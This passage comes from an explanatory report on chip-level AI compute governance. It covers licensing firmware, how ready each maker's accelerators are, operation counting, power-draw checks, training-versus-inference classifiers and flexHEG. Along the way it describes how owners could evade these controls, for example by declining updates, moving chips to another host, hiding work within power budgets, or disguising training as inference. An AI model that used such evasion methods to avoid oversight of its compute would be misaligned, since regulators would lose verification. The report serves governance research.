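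A chip can also enforce licences without a stored record. Its allowance starts at zero whenever it powers on, and it generates a nonce that the owner forwards to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that nonce only, so old licences won't work. The chip should also sign the request with its identity key. Otherwise, someone with a smuggled chip could claim that its request came from an approved one. This method needs a good random number generator, and the chip needs a new licence after every restart, which is inconvenient in a large data centre. Still, it means that the lack of a counter doesn't rule out licensing.

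### How ready each maker's chips are

Petrie's only example of a suitable chip is Nvidia's H100. Petrie infers that there is some protected memory because Nvidia's product brief lists secure boot and rollback protection, but it is unclear how much of that memory is free. The brief attributes both features to a separate controller on the board, which may be easier for an owner to tamper with than the GPU.

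In the table, "yes" means that the maker documents the feature.

| Accelerator | Secure boot | Anti-rollback | Identity | Protected counter | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, free space unknown | Needs firmware |
| Google Ironwood and TPU 8t | Yes on Ironwood, likely on 8t | Unknown | Likely | Unknown | Needs firmware, if the chip has anti-rollback |
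| Earlier TPUs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not documented |
| Amazon Trainium | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not documented |
| AMD MI350 series and MI455X | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Needs firmware, if the chip has anti-rollback |
| AMD MI300 | Likely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not documented |
| Huawei Ascend, generations with DICE | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Needs firmware, if the chip has anti-rollback |
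| Intel Gaudi | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Not documented |
| Graphcore GC200 | Unknown | Unknown | Only with an added controller | Unknown | Needs a host or board change, which an owner could undo |
| Cerebras and Groq | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not documented |

Most of these ratings depend mainly on whether the chip has anti-rollback. A chip that lacks it would probably need new silicon rather than a firmware update, because the boot code that would have to reject older firmware is fixed in the silicon. The latest AMD and Google chips probably have some form of anti-rollback, but neither company documents it. The ratings also assume that the firmware can stop a running job, which no maker other than Nvidia appears to document.

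Google and Amazon could put the licence check in the host instead. Titan and the Nitro Controller already control whether a server can start, and either could also block startup without a valid licence, so the host's readiness level is "needs firmware" for both. As with location checks, an owner could bypass this by moving the accelerator to another host. That would be harder with a TPU or Trainium chip than with an AMD card that fits an ordinary server.

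### Who signs the firmware

Secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the chip's maker, so only Google can deploy the scheme on TPUs. The same goes for AMD with Instinct and, almost certainly, Amazon with Trainium and Huawei with Ascend.

Petrie would have the maker sign the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, and the regulator sign the licences with its own key. Petrie thinks makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, since they have a commercial interest in the decision, but their servers could distribute the licence files.

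The regulator's key controls the chips only as long as the maker cooperates. The maker can sign another version with a different regulator's key, or with no licence check at all, and the chip will accept that version if its number is high enough. A thief with the maker's signing key could do the same, as could a government with power over the maker.

This matters most when the maker also runs the chips. Google would sign the firmware that restricts its own chips, so it could quietly sign an unrestricted version for its own data centres. AMD's Instinct chips are usually run by other companies, so a licence check on them would be easier to trust.

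Washington could order AMD to sign licensing firmware, but it has no such power over Huawei, just as Beijing has none over AMD. A treaty covering both countries' chips would need each government to give orders to its own companies.

### Chips that makers have already sold

An owner can decline a firmware update. Anti-rollback doesn't prevent this, because it rejects old firmware only after someone has installed the new version and raised the minimum version number. A smuggled chip on an isolated network could run its original firmware indefinitely.

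Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement or a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. Owners would then use attestation to show that they had installed the firmware and raised the minimum version. The export condition gives the strongest incentive to companies that want to keep buying chips. It may now apply to more of them, because Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a November rule requires export licences for five additional countries. In a follow-up report, CNAS (2024) proposed rewarding makers by exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it had a defined set of security features.

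None of this affects people who got their chips illegally. Google and Amazon can update the accelerators in their own data centres, but customers with a TPU or Trainium system in their own building may refuse updates, as AMD's customers have.

### Features that Intel sold by licence

Chipmakers have used signed licences before to sell features already built into the chip. The closest precedent is Intel On Demand, which let owners of some Xeon server CPUs pay to activate extra functions. According to TechSpot, these included Software Guard Extensions, a confidential computing feature, and circuits for moving and analysing data.

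To activate a feature, the customer loaded a certificate and then a signed activation file into protected storage on the CPU. According to Linux kernel documentation, the hardware verified the file before changing the CPU's configuration, and the feature became fully active after a cold restart.

On Demand also had a meter, which Intel describes as an "ever incrementing" counter of the time the CPU had been powered on, plus counters for individual features. The main counter ticked once a second by default and could run for 136 years. On CPUs with attestation enabled, the hardware could sign hashes of the licence and meter records and send them over SPDM. So a mainstream server processor has shipped with a licence check, a long-lasting usage counter and signed reports. It is unclear whether Intel's Gaudi accelerators have anything similar.

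On Demand is a limited precedent, because it unlocked extras and left the rest of the CPU working, and few people had reason to spend millions on breaking it. It also seems to have failed commercially. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a report that Intel is discontinuing the programme, and Intel archived its public code in November 2025. An earlier scheme, which let buyers of one processor pay for a code to unlock more cache, also met a hostile reception. TechRadar explains that buyers who pay for hardware generally expect to get everything it can do. A legal mandate could override that preference, but buyers would still resent it.

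### How hard would it be to break?

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a working system less than a year. Petrie's minimal version is meant to make cheating slow and expensive, and Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat it. Ansari, who is considering hardware that could support a treaty between states, is more cautious and says that hardware off-switches still require research and development. CNAS estimates that hardening the hardware would take 18 months to four years, even with serious effort from leading firms.

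The security researcher Rohlf (2024) compares such schemes to the copy protection on films and games. Rohlf worries most about an attack that works on every chip. An exploitable bug in the licensing firmware needs to be found only once, and the owner of a captured chip won't install the fix. A manufacturer can also undo a restriction by mistake. Soon after Nvidia began limiting cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards in 2021, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

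*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design for future chips that is meant to avoid a single weak point. It spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences independently and controls a piece of essential logic. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. The blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip, but they would have to be built into new chips, and makers may not want to delay a product to add them. One hardware security expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) called it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to trade performance for security.

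Buyers could also avoid the scheme by using chips without a licence check. Rohlf points out that a buyer will use whichever suitable chips have no restrictions, and every month of delay adds to the supply of unrestricted chips.

### The dispute over an off-switch

Interest in the idea has grown despite these doubts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based licensing and four include kill switches. One of the eight, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), presents licensing as a "pause button" for governments. No accelerator maker appears to have announced such a scheme.

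US lawmakers have so far concentrated on models. In *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, James (2026) reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would turn off, and when that would be justified. A chip licence raises the same questions.

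Critics of chip licensing worry that an off-switch is a security hole. CNAS replies that operating licences need no back door or secret monitoring, and Petrie's chip has no shutdown command for a hacker to imitate. But someone who stole the regulator's keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips for good. Petrie's later paper recommends keeping backups in several places, which protects against destruction but gives thieves more targets. Requiring several parties to sign each licence reduces that risk.

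Foreign buyers fear that Washington will use the switch against them. Ansari considers this the main obstacle and expects many states to reject the switch. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes open-source mechanisms under multilateral control. Who could shut the chips down would then depend on the voting rule. If three governments must all sign a licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If two signatures are enough, it takes two governments to do this, and they can do it to the third. The chipmaker can still overrule all three unless they also control the firmware key. CNAS argues that accepting the switch might let some buyers get chips that export controls would otherwise block. That could persuade a country with no good alternative, but probably not one that can buy from Huawei.

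Mistakes could also stop honest users' chips. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly stopping on a given day. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then have a false stop about every ten days, and one stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses all of them. Regulators could reduce the disruption by letting chips store several licences, making each licence last for days or weeks, and delivering replacements by satellite or courier if the network fails. But each extra day a chip can run without a new licence also gives a cheating owner another day of computing after the regulator cuts them off.

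## Could these chips report what they were used for?

A licence restricts a chip however its owner uses it, but many rules apply only to certain uses. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. Ansari points out that regulators who apply such thresholds rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

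A chip or its host could supply evidence on four questions:

- Which software did the operator load?
- Which model did that software run?
- How much computation did the chip do?
- Was the chip training a model, or only running one (inference)?

Many hosts can already prove the answer to the first question. Evidence on the other three is weaker, mainly because no maker is known to connect the accelerator's own records to a signing key.

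### The limits of a hash taken at start-up

EC2 instance attestation on Trn2, like a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel host, produces a signed hash of the software a machine started with. If the image contains one model and a program that only answers questions with it, a verifier can learn a great deal from the hash. But a developer who rents machines for research wants to try new code every day, so their image is more likely to contain general tools, such as PyTorch, and a program that runs any script it receives. The hash is then the same whether the script answers questions or trains a new model.

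The attested program can narrow this gap by hashing every script and model file before loading it, and combining the hashes in a register as in measured boot. A verifier who has the log can then recompute the register's value. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar method that the company EQTY Lab uses to document a model's training. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded afterwards. Mithril Security is building a comparable tool, AICert, but in August 2025 RAND noted that it was still under development and advised against using it in production.

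Such a log is complete only if the attested program can't run code that it hasn't hashed. If a script downloads more code after the program has hashed it, the log would miss that code. The owner could also do the forbidden work on another day, with an image that keeps no log. Petrie and Aarne point out that these records make it harder to lie about a workload but don't stop anyone from running different software. A regulator would need records that cover all of each chip's time.

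Hashes of weights can confirm that a company ran exactly the model it declared, but they are no use for spotting a prohibited model, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

### Checking the work inside the accelerator

The host can record what it sent to the accelerator, but it can't prove what the accelerator ran. GuardAIn, the research design from Huawei's laboratory, comes closer because the accelerator itself checks every program against its owners' tags before running it. To produce a usage report, the firmware would also have to sign a list of the programs it accepted and send it to a verifier. GuardAIn needed only new firmware on an existing Ascend chip, so other chipmakers might be able to do the same if their firmware controls the task queue.

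Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* includes TPU-Z, a debugging tool that engineers use to find stuck TPU cores. It reports a fingerprint of the program running on each core. Training and inference normally compile to different programs, so a verifier who had compiled the same programs could use the fingerprint to tell which was running. The fingerprint probably can't identify the model, because the weights are usually an input to the program and not part of it. Google doesn't describe any signature on the fingerprint, and software on the host reads it, so a dishonest owner could substitute a different one.

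### Audits that users can verify

A related problem is showing that the model a company offers is the one an auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution for cases where the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its test questions.

1. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
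2. The enclave runs the test. It signs a document that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and publishes the document in a transparency log.
3. A user later connects to a second enclave, which accepts the developer's weights only if their hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

A prototype built on AWS Nitro Enclaves ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Fitting the model into the enclave required compressing its weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

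The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and the GPU produced 202. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction matches the gap between an ordinary CPU and the GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU, since the same number of CPU cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

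A Trn2 instance might also suit this design, though AWS's signed document would not cover the Trainium chips that did the arithmetic. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would let each user choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the weights.

### Counting operations

For a rule like the EU's, a regulator needs a number. The usual estimate is

total operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

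Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that rate (40% utilisation) for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,500,000 = 10^25 operations, which is the EU threshold.

Any percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the total. If the true utilisation was 50%, the chips did 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and a developer that reported 40% left out a fifth of them. An error of ten percentage points is a larger share of the total when the chips are less busy. If the developer reports 10% and the true figure is 20%, half of the work is missing.

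"Utilisation" also has several meanings. On a TPU, "duty cycle" is the share of time the chip was busy with a program. "TensorCore utilization" refers to use of the main arithmetic units, which Google's library samples for ten microseconds every second. If the chips in the example were busy 90% of the time, a regulator who used duty cycle by mistake would get 2.25 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the true figure. Google's *Advanced TPU Optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a tool that also converts hardware counters into utilisation percentages for individual parts of the chip.

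AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* describes a program that collects figures from applications running on Trainium and outputs them as text. Sample output in an older version of the guide includes a count of floating-point operations for each core. With a direct count like this, the regulator would not have to estimate utilisation. AMD's profiling tools can read hardware counters of matrix operations on Instinct accelerators.

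No root of trust is known to sign these readings. Google's *Stop Training Blind* describes a telemetry program that runs in the customer's part of the machine, reads utilisation over PCIe and sends it to Google's monitoring database. This suits an engineer trying to speed up a job, who has no reason to falsify the figures. A cheating owner could change the figures before sending them or resend old ones.

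Trn2 customers could put the operation count in the free space of their signed attestation document, but the count would still come from an unattested accelerator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists what a trustworthy report would need: counter access that the owner can't tamper with, fresh readings signed with a hardware key, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Like a licence counter, the running total must also survive a restart. Intel On Demand had a persistent meter and signed reports, but its main meter counted time, not operations. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation as still needing research and development.

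### Checking the total against electricity

A regulator could also compare the declared total with the electricity used, because every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this check could miss. On an Nvidia A100, they measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. An owner can therefore do the declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the rest for hidden work.

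If the verifier knows only the total energy and the declared number format, the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed. (The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.) This is a worst-case limit, but the researchers ran a schedule that hid 0.41 times the full-speed amount. With all the additional checks and assumptions they considered, the limit fell to 0.059. For the cluster in the example, that would be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 15% of the declared total.

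That lower limit is not currently achievable in practice. It requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can yet establish. They also measured individual A100s, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to a large cluster or to a TPU.

### Telling training from inference

Training leaves a physical trace. To answer a question, a model passes data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. Researchers have tried to recognize this pattern using a chip's own counters and measurements taken outside the chip.

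Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs. Then, over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to detect it anyway. In the last round, the side disguising the training had a copy of the classifier.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables. The owner's software can't forge what the probe measures. They tested 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work and found that the update to the weights was the easiest part of training to recognize.

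*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but tested only whether the GPU was doing the work its owner had declared. The detector learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need examples of cheating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated searching the power use of whole data centres for the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second.

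| Signal | Hardware tested | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built-in counters | Nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Current probe | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Current probe, compared with declared work | One Nvidia H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with training flagged | Included in the main result |
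| Power of a whole data centre | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows detected; 87% of runs over a day |

The hardest disguise for both classifiers to detect was to train only a small set of added weights and mix the updates with a lot of inference. Such disguises slow training down, and the four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, an owner could hide the rhythm by varying the work in each step, but small-scale tests suggested that training would then take roughly two to four times as much computation.

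High accuracy can still mean many false alarms. The classifier based on counters mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. Among 10,000 chips doing permitted work, that would be about 300 false alarms in each round of checks. A regulator could reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but on one GPU running one very small model. Its alarm threshold also depends on honest recordings, so an inspector would have to watch them being made. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of these recordings, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

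None of these experiments used a TPU, Trainium or Instinct accelerator. The counter-based classifier was at least 99% accurate on Nvidia GPU models it had not been trained on. But other makers' chips have different counters and schedule their work differently, so a regulator would need new recordings for each.

Another approach tries to do without trusted counters or probes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) measured how a GPU's response times and memory delays change when it is busy. These tests can reveal use even when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host, but they give statistical hints rather than a signed total.

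### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is for a small, separate computer that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its use follows certain rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea, known as flexHEG, in a series commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the work and signs a certificate if it complies with the rules. If someone tampers with the hardware, a "secure enclosure" around it either reveals the tampering or permanently disables the accelerator. The rules can change only if enough of the agreed parties approve.

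Petrie and Aarne show how such processors could count the operations that went into a single model, which a total for each chip can't do. Suppose chip A does 30 units of work and sends its result to chip B, which does another 20. B's result carries a list showing 30 units for A and 20 for B. If chip C then receives data from both A and B, it can use the list to avoid counting A's 30 units twice. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

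A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model elsewhere and bringing it back as new data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the processor could delay it. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations and outside data were held for three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

How much new hardware flexHEG needs depends on the version:

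- Signed logs from a confidential virtual machine need no new hardware on hosts that support one, but they inherit the CPU's weaknesses against physical attack.
- A firmware version could use processors already inside the accelerator. Only the maker could sign it, and outsiders would find it hard to audit.
- A stronger version puts the guarantee processor in a new network card, where data enters and leaves the server, and adds an enclosure. This is a host or board change.
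- Building the processor into the accelerator needs new silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

The network card is less promising for TPUs and Trainium than for servers whose accelerators communicate mainly through such cards. Ironwood and Trainium3 chips exchange data over their makers' own links, which a network card can't monitor. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment of guarantee processors by 2027, but no accelerator maker appears to have announced one.

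### How ready each maker's chips are

| Accelerator | Host software loaded | Program run on the accelerator | Signed count of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | In service | Needs firmware | Needs firmware |
| Google Ironwood and TPU 8t | In service, but only Google can check it | Needs firmware, if the chip has an identity key | Needs firmware, if the chip has an identity key |
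| Earlier TPUs | In service, but only Google can check it | Not documented | Not documented |
| Amazon Trainium | In service on Trn2 | Not documented | Not documented |
| AMD MI350 series and MI455X | In service, with an EPYC host | Needs firmware | Needs firmware |
| AMD MI300 | In service, with an EPYC host | Not documented | Not documented |
| Huawei Ascend, generations with DICE | In service, with a suitable Kunpeng host | Needs firmware | Needs firmware |
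| Intel Gaudi | In service, with a suitable CPU | Needs firmware | Needs firmware |
| Graphcore GC200 | In service, with a suitable CPU | Needs a host or board change | Needs a host or board change |
| Cerebras and Groq | Needs a host or board change at most | Not documented | Not documented |

The "needs firmware" ratings assume that the security processor can read the accelerator's counters and task queue. No maker documents that it can, so some of these chips may need new silicon instead.

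A classifier that relies on counters needs the same signed readings as an operation count, so the last column applies to it too. An outside probe doesn't need those readings, because it doesn't rely on the chip to report anything. It counts as a host or board change for every maker, and somebody would have to guard it.

### What a usage report gives away

The evidence that reveals the most about how a chip was used also exposes the most confidential information. A hash of the host's software reveals little to someone who doesn't already have a copy of that software. Rahman and Tajdari chose their nine counters partly because the counters don't expose a model's weights or training data. A fast probe may reveal more than the regulator asked for. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from a chip revealed a neural network's design and weights. Snapshots of an accelerator's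 memory, which auditors could use to verify a log, would contain the model.

Confidential computing makes usage reporting harder. Nvidia turns off the H100's performance counters in confidential mode, so that nobody can use them to infer a customer's secrets. A regulator who wanted signed counts from a confidential machine would need the chip to record them where the operator can't read them, and to release only coarse totals.

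FlexHEG would do the checking beside the chip and release only the result. Logs could also stay with the developer unless an incident required an investigation, or go to the regulator after a delay. Either way, the developer has to trust that the checker won't leak information, and the regulator has to trust that its results are accurate, so Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open. A developer whose secret but permitted project was mistaken for prohibited training might still have to reveal the project to show that it was allowed.
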